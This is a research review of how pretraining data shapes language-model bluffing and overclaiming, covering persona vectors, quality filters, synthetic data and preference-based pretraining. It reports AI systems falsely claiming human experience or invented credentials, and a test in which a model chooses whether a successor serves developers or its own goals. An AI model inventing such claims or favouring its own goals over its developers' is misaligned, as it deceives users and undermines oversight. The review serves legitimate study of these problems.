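Real activity has thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose $v$ is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. If an example's activity differs from the model's own by (3, 4), Δ is (9 + 16)/5 = 5, which would flag the example. A difference of (4, −3) is just as large, but Δ is (12 − 12)/5 = 0 because none of the difference is towards hallucination.

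According to the textbook, this comparison catches problems that a language model misses when it only reads the examples. Under the missing-knowledge explanation, an example can be harmful even if it contains no error. An answer that correctly gives Tom Hale's birthday, for instance, would pass a fact check. But if the model's own answer would have been "I don't know," the confident answer might differ from it in the direction of hallucination, and the comparison could flag it.

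The textbook also describes adding the vector *during* fine-tuning to prevent an unwanted change. With the vector already present, the model can fit the examples without shifting in that direction itself, so less of the trait should remain once the researchers remove the vector.

A persona vector may not capture ordinary bluffing. If the contrasting instructions used to find it include one to make things up, the vector may represent invention on request, which needn't work the same way as unprompted bluffing. Chen and colleagues partly address this concern with their finding that prompts and training data can both shift a model along the same vectors. Still, the method measures where a given model is along a vector and where an example would push it. It can't show whether pretraining put the model there.

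### Claims of human experience

A model can invent its character's history as well as its knowledge. In 2025, Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, reported that o3 claimed to have used a MacBook Pro. The model also attributed its errors to using the computer, for example claiming that it had miscopied a number because the screen had split it across two lines. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending business that told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

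They attribute these claims to the model drawing on human characters to play the Assistant. Someone who had checked a calculation might well have used a laptop, so the model includes one in its answer. The explanation is convincing for the blazer, because an employee could have written the same message truthfully, while customers are unlikely to believe that a chatbot wears a blazer and the model gains nothing from the claim.

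Rewards during training are a serious alternative explanation for o3's claim that it ran code on a laptop. If a grader can't check what a model did and gives more credit to answers that mention checking, reinforcement learning will favour "I ran this code" whether or not it is true. The detail about the MacBook could still come from human text. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to know whether o3's base model made such claims when playing an assistant, and whether they became more common during reinforcement learning.

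A third possibility is that o3 made more claims of every kind. OpenAI reported that o3 made more claims overall than o1, an earlier reasoning model, and so made both more correct claims and more hallucinated ones. This finding came from factual tests, one of which asked about people, so it may not apply to claims about laptops.

Diep studied invented credentials more systematically in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), testing 16 open models under six prompts. Each model had 50 conversations per prompt, and in each conversation it answered four questions about the source and limits of its expertise, such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?" Another language model then judged whether each of the 19,200 answers acknowledged, even indirectly, that it came from an AI.

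| Role in the prompt | Answers acknowledging an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

In one conversation, a model playing a neurosurgeon described attending medical school, completing a six-year residency and performing thousands of operations over 25 years. Of these details, the prompt had supplied only the 25 years of experience. The conversation also included admissions of uncertainty and limits, so a model can hedge its advice while inventing the qualifications behind it.

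These figures measure how often models didn't disclose that they were AI, not how often they invented a career. Some of these omissions also came from following instructions, because Diep had told the models that they were experienced professionals. The differences between roles are hard to interpret because the neurosurgeon prompt mentioned fame and top hospitals, while the financial adviser prompt mentioned only hundreds of clients.

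A second experiment kept the neurosurgeon persona and varied one instruction. The models acknowledged being AI in 22.7% of answers under the original prompt. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised this only to 26.2%, but "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. Telling the models they were "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered it to 12.4%. The models evidently had the information they needed to say they were AI, and the instructions determined how often they used it.

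The models also differed greatly in how often they acknowledged being an AI, from 2.8% to 74.2% of answers across the four professions. Model size explained very little of this variation. Post-training may explain more, but Diep compared finished models that differed in many ways at once, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

### Whether the characters come from pretraining

The best evidence that pretraining supplies the Assistant's manner comes from the internal activity of base models. In 2025, Lu and colleagues found a direction in a model's internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, which they call the Assistant Axis. The Assistant lies at one end, close to helpful human professionals. According to Marks and colleagues, the same axis exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant. Pushing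 a finished assistant model's activity away from the Assistant end can make it answer as if it were not an AI.

Post-training therefore appears to start from a professional character that the base model can already play. But finding such a character in a base model doesn't show whether the character bluffs or which documents it came from. The model could have learned it from text by careful doctors as easily as from text by overconfident ones.

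Marks and colleagues also cite studies that found some internal features only in post-trained models. These features were rare (less than 1% in one study), but they often concerned refusals and responses to false information. Both are closely related to bluffing, so post-training may add something new in this area. Features reused from pretraining may also be easier to interpret, which would make pretraining look more important than it is.

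Unlike these studies, an older one by Joshi and colleagues, *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), changed the pretraining text, though on a small scale. They proposed that models learn to recognise a truthful kind of writer, because people who are right about one thing tend to be right about others and to write like one another. They could predict whether a model's answer would be truthful before the model wrote it, and fine-tuning on true answers about some topics made the model more truthful about others.

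They also trained models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic text attributed to imaginary writers. The models learned to treat a writer as generally truthful when the training data showed that writers who were right about one operation were usually right about the others. The experiment tested truthfulness, not confidence, and arithmetic is much simpler than web text. But it suggests that the amount of bluffing in a corpus may matter less than whether a model can tell from the text which writers are bluffing.

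## Filtering web text and training on curated collections

Developers train language models on only part of the web, using software to select the documents, and this selection could change how much a model bluffs. If models bluff mainly because they copy human writing, leaving out documents that contain bluffing should reduce it in the base model. However, most research on document selection has measured accuracy or safety, and very little has measured confidence.

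### How a quality filter works

FineWeb-Edu is a public corpus made by filtering a larger one, FineWeb. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes how its makers take text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and remove adult sites, non-English pages, near-duplicates and pages full of repeated or very short lines. A quality filter then selects from what remains.

1. A large language model, Llama 3 70B, rates a sample of pages for educational value, from 0 to 5.
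2. A much smaller model, the classifier, learns to predict those ratings, because running the large model on every page would cost too much.
3. The classifier scores every page, and the developers drop pages below a cut-off.

A cut-off of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens and a cut-off of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion. The makers trained small models on the text kept at several cut-offs, and *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that 3 gave the best average accuracy on standard tests. Selecting a corpus by test accuracy could make a model more or less prone to bluffing without anyone noticing.

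*AboutMe* (2024) lists older filters, including the one used for GPT-3, that favoured pages resembling Wikipedia, books or pages that Reddit users had linked to. A newer filter, from the DCLM project, favours text resembling a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Such a filter might favour people who write like a chatbot, and so bring some of the style that models learn in post-training into pretraining. Filters also differ a good deal in which sites they rank highly. When *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared a DCLM-based classifier with FineWeb-Edu's, only 368 websites appeared in the top thousand of both.

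### Whether filters remove hedges

People answering questions on Stack Exchange often write "I think", but the phrase is rare in textbooks and encyclopedias. A filter that selects for textbook-like prose might therefore remove many hedged answers along with the junk, leaving a corpus in which nearly every claim is unhedged.

Quality filters respond to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) asked a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from two other classifiers rose by about 0.4. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of pages passed a cut-off of 3 only after rewriting. The model may have changed some of the content, and the study doesn't report how rewriting affected hedging.

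FineWeb-Edu's filter probably keeps many forum pages, although it could still favor the ones that read like textbooks. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, then looked for the mix that most helped small models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The best mix contained extra academic writing and extra question-and-answer forums, and FineWeb-Edu's filter favored similar kinds of pages.

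Wettig and colleagues also built a corpus with the same mix of topics and formats as FineWeb-Edu but without its scoring of individual pages. Training on it kept up to 84% of the filter's benefit. A developer could therefore probably keep hedged forum answers without losing much accuracy.

Filters may remove boosters as well. FineWeb-Edu contains a smaller share of pages about business and entertainment than FineWeb, and promotional writing probably contains many boosters. Filtering could therefore make a corpus's overall tone more or less confident.

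None of these studies counted hedges or boosters before and after filtering, and no one else seems to have published such a count. It would be easy to do, since both corpora are public. Someone could take the phrase search that Zhou and colleagues ran on Stack Exchange and run it on pages above and below the cut-off, counting forums separately.

Filtering also removes facts, which may matter more. Moving FineWeb-Edu's cut-off from 2 to 3 keeps about a quarter of the text. Suppose a birthday appears on five pages, and each has a one-in-four chance of surviving. The chance that none survives is

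$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^5 \approx 24\%$$

and the chance that exactly one does is about 40%. Real pages about the same person often resemble each other, so they will tend to survive or disappear together. Still, a strict filter leaves more facts that appear once or never, and the missing-knowledge explanation predicts more bluffing about those facts, however careful the remaining writers are.

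### Removing text about AI, or adding better examples

The closest thing to a controlled test of how the corpus affects behaviour looked at a habit other than overclaiming or bluffing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave badly partly because their training text contains so much about AI systems behaving badly. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text.

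The researchers removed most discussion of AI from one model's corpus. A keyword list flagged about 9% of the documents, including stories about villains such as HAL 9000, and the researchers replaced them with repeats of other documents. They trained other models with additional synthetic documents, about 1% of the text, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and choose either well or badly.

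The test had 4,174 questions, each with a choice between two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held out the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, which for the post-trained models was measured when they were told "You are an AI assistant".

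| Pretraining text | Base, covered | Base, held out | Post-trained, covered | Post-trained, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 38.8% |
| AI discussion removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| Ordinary, plus bad examples | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 19.1% |
| Ordinary, plus good examples | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 9.6% |
| AI discussion removed, plus good examples | 4.2% | 4.0% | 10.6% | 8.8% |

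Adding good examples helped much more than removing text. In models trained on the good examples, filtering lowered the rate on the covered questions by only another 5 points before post-training and 2 points after it. When the prompt didn't describe the assistant, the filtered version did slightly worse (15.6% against 13.2%). Filtering without the good examples kept more of its benefit, with a gap of about 10 points after post-training.

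The model pretrained with bad examples behaved better after post-training than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to plenty of bad behaviour may make a model easier to train out of it. This explanation is at best incomplete, because models given the bad examples only near the end of pretraining still behaved worse than the ordinary model after post-training. If the explanation is right, removing every bluff from a corpus could make bluffing harder to correct later.

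None of this measures overclaiming. Some of the questions concern deception, but a model that picks the honest option from a list might still invent Tom Hale's birthday. The good examples also barely changed the base models' scores on broad personality traits, so they may have taught something fairly narrow. Stories with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, were much less effective than documents about situations like those in the test. Similarly, general descriptions of modest assistants might do little to reduce bluffing compared with examples of an assistant saying it doesn't know a fact.

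The experiment is still a useful model for a study of bluffing because it held most other things constant. The models had the same architecture and post-training, and their factual recall was similar, at 9% to 11% on a test of facts of varying popularity. But each version was trained only once, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the smaller gaps.

The result also bears on the persona explanation, because a small amount of text about how AI systems behave changed the models' choices substantially while the text about people stayed the same. How a corpus describes AI may therefore influence an assistant more than how people in it behave.

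### Whether a model with a gap in its knowledge admits it

Filtering can also create a large gap in what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon, then trained filtered and unfiltered models of the same size on the same amount of text. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. Tice and colleagues later used the unfiltered model as the starting point for the ordinary model in the table.

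The filtered models scored at about chance on the stricter of two tests of the removed subject, with no apparent loss of other knowledge. They also resisted relearning the subject during further training on 300 million tokens about it. They could still use a passage containing the answer when it was in the prompt.

Someone asking such a model about the missing subject would want it to say that it doesn't know. The two main tests can't show whether it would, because neither allowed "I don't know" as an answer. One was multiple choice with four options, and the other compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer. A model that would bluff in conversation could get the same score as one that would decline to answer. These models also hadn't learned to act as assistants.

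*DETER* (2026) points out that filtering gives a model no explicit signal about how to behave on the removed subject, so its behaviour there comes from the remaining text. That text is full of confident answers to questions about related subjects. The missing-knowledge explanation therefore predicts that a filtered model will bluff about the removed subject.

This would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give the filtered and unfiltered models the same post-training, ask both open questions about the removed subject and about others, and count unhedged wrong answers, hedged answers and admissions of ignorance. The post-training examples would have to avoid the removed subject, since training the filtered model to answer questions it lacks the knowledge for might itself teach it to bluff.

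*DETER* adds a second step to filtering. While training the model on the remaining text, the researchers also run updates that suppress learning from some of the removed medical documents. This aims to make the model's ignorance last, which is different from teaching it to admit that ignorance.

### Whether a filter could remove bluffs

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on general tendencies. A precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, which a filter can find. A tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on any particular fact, and other researchers found that filtering toxic text sometimes left models easier to manipulate. Bluffing seems more like toxicity, because anyone can bluff about anything in any kind of document.

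This is only a hypothesis, and the results from Tice and colleagues count somewhat against it, because removing discussion of AI did reduce misaligned choices. But their filtering task was easier because discussion of AI can be found by its vocabulary, whereas a made-up birth date reads the same as a checked one. Identifying bluffs would require knowing what each writer knew. From the text alone, a filter could at most compare claims with other sources, which would catch falsehoods but miss lucky guesses and could wrongly flag honest mistakes.

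Dropping whole documents would also be wasteful, since a forum thread might contain one bluff and three good answers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual tokens gave a better trade-off than removing documents, and that it became more effective as models grew. The method could in principle remove only the bluff, but its classifier recognises subject matter, so developers would still need a way to identify bluffs. Persona vectors might do better, because they can flag text that would push a model towards making things up. Developers could also rewrite a suspect passage instead of deleting it.

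### Textbook-style text and the phi models

Microsoft trained its phi models on an unusually large share of carefully prepared text. For the 14-billion-parameter phi-4, it used other language models to turn web pages, books and code into exercises, discussions and worked solutions. This synthetic text made up 40% of the training mix, and rewrites that stayed closer to the original web pages made up another 15%.

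*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained only on synthetic data hallucinated more, though it doesn't say how much more. If careless web writing were the main source of bluffing, these models should have bluffed less. The report also compared a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic data with phi-3-medium, an earlier model whose training data also included filtered web pages. The new model did better on most tests, scoring 12.1 points higher on a programming test, but it scored 14.8 points lower on trivia.

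This is what the missing-knowledge explanation predicts, since the cleaner corpus evidently taught the model fewer facts. But the comparison changed several things at once. The synthetic corpus contained new sources, and training repeated each one more than twenty times. Its text came from language models that also bluff, so the model may still have copied bluffing from it. The report gives accuracy but no measure of confidence.

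One step in preparing the data may also have discouraged admissions of ignorance. The researchers had a model answer each question several times. They discarded questions as too easy if every answer agreed, and as too difficult or ambiguous if the answers were entirely inconsistent. For the rest, they used the most common answer in place of a verified one. This is a sensible way to choose reasoning exercises, but it removes many of the questions for which "I don't know" would be the right reply, and it can lead to training that treats an answer as correct when the model gave it in only four of ten attempts.

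Abdin and colleagues used post-training to reduce bluffing, with examples and preference pairs that favoured declining to answer over making something up. They report that without this step phi-4 would almost never have declined a question it couldn't answer. As post-training went on, the model attempted fewer and fewer SimpleQA questions, which it rarely got right. Its score on that test fell below the base model's. They accepted the lower score because they thought the new behaviour was better for users. This is an example of the conflict Kalai and colleagues describe between test scores and honest behaviour.

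Even so, the finished phi-4 sometimes invented a biography when asked about a plausible name.

### Openly licensed and historical text

Some developers train models only on openly licensed text, such as government documents and books that are out of copyright. Others use only text written before a certain year. These corpora contain a different mix of writers from the ordinary web, but if models trained on them bluff more or less than ordinary models, the difference may not come from how those writers expressed themselves.

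But such corpora also contain different facts. A model trained on nothing written after 1930 will know little about most of the subjects in a modern test, so it will have more opportunities to bluff. If it bluffed more than a web-trained model, we couldn't tell whether it had learned the habit from Victorian encyclopedias or lacked the answers. A fair comparison would need questions that both models had the same chance of learning to answer.

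One advantage of historical text is that no chatbot wrote it. If a base model trained only on old books invented details about a nonexistent town, bluffs by earlier chatbots couldn't be the cause. Researchers would have to test the model before post-training, because developers often use a modern model to write post-training examples.

### Fine-tuning on scientific text

Scientists are supposed to match their claims to their evidence, so training on scientific text might make a model more careful. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* and, unlike the studies above, tried to measure overclaiming directly. They gave 18 models 2,500 prompts asking for a 200-word paragraph about a scientific concept, then for references to support it. Sixteen of the models were open, including seven pairs of a scientific model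 and the general model it was developed from.

The study defines an overclaim as a statement that exaggerates a finding's scope, exclusivity or certainty, but it measures only certainty. One program scored the wording of each sentence from 1 to 6. For internal confidence, the researchers averaged the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. These are the median results across the open models, with higher figures meaning more support or more confidence:

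| Measure | General models | Scientific models |
|---|---|---|
| Support in a survey article on the subject | 0.667 | 0.632 |
| Support in web search results (six models) | 0.647 | 0.600 |
| Certainty of wording | 4.837 | 4.869 |
| Internal confidence | −0.125 | −0.154 |

Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the scientific models are less confident internally but more assertive in their wording. They suggest that fine-tuning teaches the assertive style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. The evidence for this is thin, though it would fit the missing-knowledge explanation well.

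The difference in wording is only 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 6. The difference in internal confidence is equivalent to a typical token probability of 86% instead of 88%. The results also varied between pairs. The scientific model's wording was more assertive in four pairs, less assertive in two and about the same in one. Its internal confidence was lower in four pairs and higher in three. Only two of the seven pairs, those based on Qwen3 8B and Tülu 2 7B, showed both more assertive wording and lower internal confidence.

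SciLitLLM, one of the exceptions, is particularly hard to reconcile with the explanation. Its developers trained it on 73,000 textbooks and 625,000 journal articles, yet both sizes of the model were less assertive than their general counterparts.

The scientific models also scored lower overall for valid references. They may not have invented more references, because a model that gave none also scored zero. SciTulu 7B gave an average of 0.2 references per prompt, and often just repeated the two examples in the instructions.

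The researchers gave every model the same prompts, but they couldn't control how developers had trained the scientific models. Some developers continued pretraining on papers, some only fine-tuned on example answers, and one added a search system. The general models were also assistants rather than base models. Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge these differences and say that nobody has fully validated their two measures as tests of overclaiming. The study supports the view that training on scientific text doesn't automatically make a model more accurate or careful, but it can't show that the style of the text made models overclaim.

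### The missing experiment: equal facts, different manner

A fair test of whether models copy human overclaiming and bluffing needs corpora that contain the same facts but differ in how people respond when they don't know something. None of the studies above used such corpora. The facts would be easiest to control if they were about invented people.

Suppose the researchers write profiles of 20,000 invented people and include each birthday the same number of times in every corpus. They then add forum threads in which someone asks for the birthday of some other invented person. In half of the threads, the person who replies knows the date and states it. The other half differ between four corpora:

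- In the honest corpus, people who don't know the date say so.
- In the hedged corpus, they guess and add "maybe" or "I think".
- In the bluffing corpus, they make up a date and state it flatly.
- In the silent corpus, they don't reply, and unrelated text takes up the space.

Everything else would stay the same, including the rest of the web text, the model size and the amount of training. The researchers would first ask each base model about the 20,000 people in the profiles, to check that all four had learned the facts equally well. They would then ask about people who appear in none of the corpora, and count the dates given without a hedge, the dates given with one, and answers such as "I don't know."

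The silent corpus matters most because its threads contain neither bluffs nor admissions of ignorance. If models bluff mainly by copying, a model trained on it should bluff much less than one trained on the bluffing corpus. If they bluff mainly because they lack knowledge, both models should state dates without hedging at about the same rate, because every reply to a birthday question in either corpus is an unhedged date.

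The honest corpus would show how much admissions help. Let $q$ be the share of people replying who don't know the date, and $b$ the share of those who bluff instead of admitting it. The share of replies that state a date flatly is then

$$1 - q(1 - b)$$

A calibrated base model that can't distinguish questions people would be unable to answer from the rest should give flat dates at this rate. With $q$ at 50%, the rate is 100% if everyone bluffs and 50% if nobody does. On the real web, people who don't know an answer mostly stay silent, so $q$ is probably much smaller. If $q$ were 5%, replacing every bluff with an admission would lower the rate only from 100% to 95%.

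A model might do better than this by learning that people tend to admit ignorance about names that are rare in its training data. To test this, the researchers could vary whether people unknown to everyone in a thread have profiles elsewhere in the corpus. If none do, a rare name reliably predicts "I don't know." In real text, writers' ignorance is much less closely tied to how rare a name is in the training data, so testing only a corpus without those profiles would make honest text look more effective than it is.

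The researchers should also ask about topics other than birthdays, such as the melting points of invented minerals or papers by invented authors. If the bluffing corpus increased bluffing only about birthdays, the model would have learned the pattern of one kind of thread, not a general habit of bluffing. Another version of the experiment could attribute the bluffs to AI assistants instead of forum users. If this had a larger effect on the model when it was playing an assistant, that would support the persona explanation.

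Each base model would then go through two kinds of post-training, one that rewards only correct answers and one that also gives some credit for admitting ignorance. If all four models bluffed equally often after the first kind, the incentive explanation would be correct for finished assistants, even if the corpora had clearly affected the base models.

A well-funded research group could afford this experiment. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training each of their models at about $35,000, including post-training, so three training runs on each of four corpora would cost roughly $420,000, plus the second kind of post-training. Repeating the runs would help separate the effect of the text from chance, and testing many saved copies of each model would guard against being misled by the sudden swings that Wen and colleagues found during pretraining.

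A version that needs less compute could start from one existing base model and add the threads in a short final stage. Tice and colleagues used a billion tokens for a stage like this, compared with 550 billion for all of pretraining. But documents added that late changed their base models more than documents spread throughout training, and part of the difference disappeared after post-training. The short version could show whether models can learn to bluff from such threads, but it would probably exaggerate how much they learn from bluffs scattered across the web.

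## Rewriting, labelling and rewarding text during pretraining

Developers can change what a model learns from a document instead of filtering it out. Suppose someone on a family-history forum asks for Tom Hale's birthday and another user makes one up. Software could replace the made-up date with an admission of ignorance, label the thread as unreliable, or have the model write its own reply and reward a good one.

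### Why keep bad text

Some of the text that users give a model will contain guesses and false claims. A model trained only on careful writing has never had to continue such text, so it may add another guess. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model which never sees unsafe or false passages doesn't learn to steer away from them. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) also argues for keeping such passages in the training data, partly because heavy filtering reduces a model's abilities.

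The most direct evidence concerns harmful content. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They trained one model only on safe text. For the others, they added material made from harmful pages, either from the start of training or after 20% or 60% of it. This material included pages rewritten to explain the danger and conversations in which an assistant declined a harmful request. With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the base models.

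That model also lacked the examples of declining, so the result doesn't show that bad text is useful by itself. In the *Alignment Pretraining* experiments, removing text about AI improved base models' choices. But the safe-only model also answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model that had the extra material from the start. If the missing-knowledge explanation is right, a model that knows less should bluff more.

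Rewriting can lose facts too. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a language model turned a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation where a parent explains racism to a child. The part of the conversation printed in the paper mentions neither the year nor the city.

### Self-improving pretraining

Tan and colleagues at Meta published their method in January 2026 and have since revised it. It uses a stronger, post-trained model to help train a new one.

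1. The software splits a document into a prefix and a continuation of 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words.
2. The stronger model can rewrite the continuation. The prefix stays as it was, so the new model still sees any bad text in it but learns a better way to go on.
3. The new model writes continuations of its own, up to 16 in the main experiments.
4. The stronger model judges the candidates, which can include the original continuation, the rewrite and the new model's attempts.
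5. Training makes the best candidate more likely and the worst less likely, usually with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Early in training, the original or the rewrite usually wins because the new model writes badly. Its own attempts win more often as it improves.

The factuality experiment used the judge, gpt-oss-120b, but no rewriter. The judge compared each of the 16 attempts with the original continuation and gave it 1 point for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one. The researchers added a separate score for general quality.

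The experiment started from a pretrained Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. The model's average factuality score rose from 42.3 to 57.6, a relative gain of 36.2%. A copy that received ordinary further pretraining scored 44.0. The gain over that copy, which is the fairer comparison, is about 31%.

| Test | Starting model | Ordinary further pretraining | Self-improving pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
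| Continuing web text | 36.6 | 35.4 | 63.5 |
| FActScore | 50.0 | 48.9 | 69.3 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 50.0 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| HaluEval, questions | 50.1 | 51.4 | 58.5 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 50.0 | 61.5 | 84.7 |
| TruthfulQA, first version | 22.4 | 21.5 | 27.7 |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 35.9 | 35.5 | 42.5 |

On web text, gpt-oss-120b graded the results with the same instructions it had used as the judge during training. Some of that large gain may therefore come from the trained model learning what this judge accepts. The TruthfulQA gains are smaller but more convincing, because those tests are multiple-choice and need no judge.

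Tan and colleagues also trained models from scratch, but they report only quality and safety for those, so they haven't shown a factuality gain from scratch. These models' average safety score rose from 85.2 to 97.5. Ordinary training on the rewritten continuations, with no judge, reached 96.7, so rewriting alone can produce most of the safety improvement. The factuality experiment didn't test rewriting alone, so it is unknown whether that would also reduce bluffing.

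### What the judge rewards

The judge is instructed to treat the human continuation as true. If the forum user invented 3 July as Tom Hale's birthday, a model that repeated the date could get full marks, while one that gave the real date could be marked down for contradicting the human. The judge may also use its own knowledge, but that won't help with an obscure person. This version of the method therefore does little to stop a model from copying people's bluffs.

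It does more to address the incentive to guess. The instructions penalise claims that look false but not vague or off-topic writing, so a model that avoids giving a date can get the full factuality point, while one that gives a wrong date may get nothing. Tests that mark answers only as right or wrong favour guessing instead. The quality score could still favour specific claims, and Tan and colleagues don't report how often the model hedged or admitted ignorance.

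Some score for quality is necessary. In one of the safety experiments, a model trained on its own single attempts without a judge ended up writing meaningless strings of words and symbols, which scored 99.5 for safety. A model could also avoid false statements by writing nonsense.

A model can also become more factual without becoming better calibrated. It may get more statements right and still word the wrong ones as firmly as before. Its internal probabilities could even become less reliable, since DPO made models more overconfident in several post-training studies.

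A judge that saw all 16 attempts could help with this. If the attempts give 16 different birthdays, the model evidently doesn't know the date, and the judge could reward an attempt that says so.

### PretrainRL

*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv et al., 2026) argues that models often state falsehoods because a corpus mentions some facts far more often than others. If a corpus contains a thousand statements that Brand A's shoes are red and only one that Brand B's are blue, a model may learn that shoes are red and ignore the brand. For a subject $s$, relation $p$ and answer $o$, the model should learn $P(o \mid s, p)$ but learns something closer to $P(o \mid p)$, which leaves out the subject.

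This is a variant of the missing-knowledge explanation. The model has seen the right answer but gives a more common one instead, which can happen even if nobody in the corpus bluffed. The method, published in February 2026, tries to make the model less likely to give the common answer while teaching it the right one.

1. The researchers ask a base model factual questions and collect its most probable answers.
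2. For each type of question, they find the 20 wrong answers that come up most often.
3. They pair each correct answer with five of these, chosen at random.
4. They train the model with DPO to prefer the correct answer in each pair, while also continuing ordinary next-word training on the correct answers.

The total penalty is

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{CT}}$$

where $L_{\text{CT}}$ is the ordinary pretraining penalty and λ sets its weight. The second part is needed because DPO can widen the gap between two answers just by making the wrong one less likely, which leaves the right one as improbable as before. On PopQA, a set of questions that are mostly about obscure subjects, neither part worked as well alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

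| Model | Before | DPO only | Next-word training only | PretrainRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1 | 9.7 | 30.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 13.1 | 38.5 | 48.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 23.7 | 15.7 | 13.4 | 50.2 |

These gains are less impressive than they look, because the researchers trained the models on facts from the same question sets they used for testing, and repeated the PopQA facts three times. The scores therefore measure how well a model memorised answers it had been given, and Qwen3-4B still got 62% of them wrong. Oddly, next-word training on the correct answers made Llama3-8B much worse, perhaps because the training settings didn't suit it.

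In one example from Liu and colleagues, a model had to say what Yungay is the capital of. The correct answer, Yungay Province, came 29th on its list, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. They take this as a sign that the model had a latent memory of the answer. But the answer repeats a name from the question, so a model that knew nothing about Yungay could have listed it too.

PretrainRL can't help with facts that are missing from the training data. If no document gives Tom Hale's birthday, there is no correct answer to promote, and making 3 July less likely only makes other dates more likely. The right response in that case is "I don't know". Liu and colleagues object that teaching models to say this merely conceals hallucination, which is a fair complaint when the model could have learned the answer. Their experiments didn't measure whether models admitted ignorance or were well calibrated.

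The training might also have side effects. Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on facts that were new to it could make it less accurate about other facts. Liu and colleagues found little change in most general abilities, although Qwen3-4B's score on a set of reasoning tasks fell from 71.8 to 66.1. They didn't test whether the model had become more likely to bluff about subjects the training didn't cover.

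### Tags for good and bad text

Korbak and colleagues kept bad text in the training data but labelled it. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it. The model learned what kind of text follows each tag, and the researchers gave it the "good" tag when it generated text. This way, the model could learn vocabulary and facts from bad passages without imitating them.

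Those models had 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers tested offensive language, personal information and the style of Python code. They mention falsehoods as a reason for the work but didn't test for them. Tagging cut the average offensiveness score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general abilities more than any other method. Tagging throughout pretraining was more effective than tagging only in the last half or tenth of it.

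Tags would address bluffing that a model copies from its training text. The scorer would first have to recognise bluffs, which is as hard for tagging as it is for filtering. Even a perfect scorer might achieve little. Suppose 100 people reply to questions about birthdays: 95 know the date and state it, three make one up, and two admit that they don't know. A model that copies these replies will give a date 98% of the time. If the scorer tags the three bluffs as bad, 97 good replies remain, and 95 of them, still about 98%, give a date. Because good replies mostly come from people who know the answer, a model given the "good" tag would bluff about Tom Hale almost as often as before.

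### Web addresses and reliable sources

Web addresses take less work to obtain than other labels because most corpora already contain them. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's name before each document for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the last 10%. Trained on 160 billion tokens, their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Its TruthfulQA score was 38.5%, compared with 35.2% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. More training or stricter data selection raised the ordinary model's score to 37.8%, so most of the TruthfulQA gain isn't specific to addresses.

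Replacing the addresses with random strings worked just as well on average. Marking which documents came from the same site was therefore enough, and the model didn't need to recognise "wikipedia.org" as the name of a reputable one.

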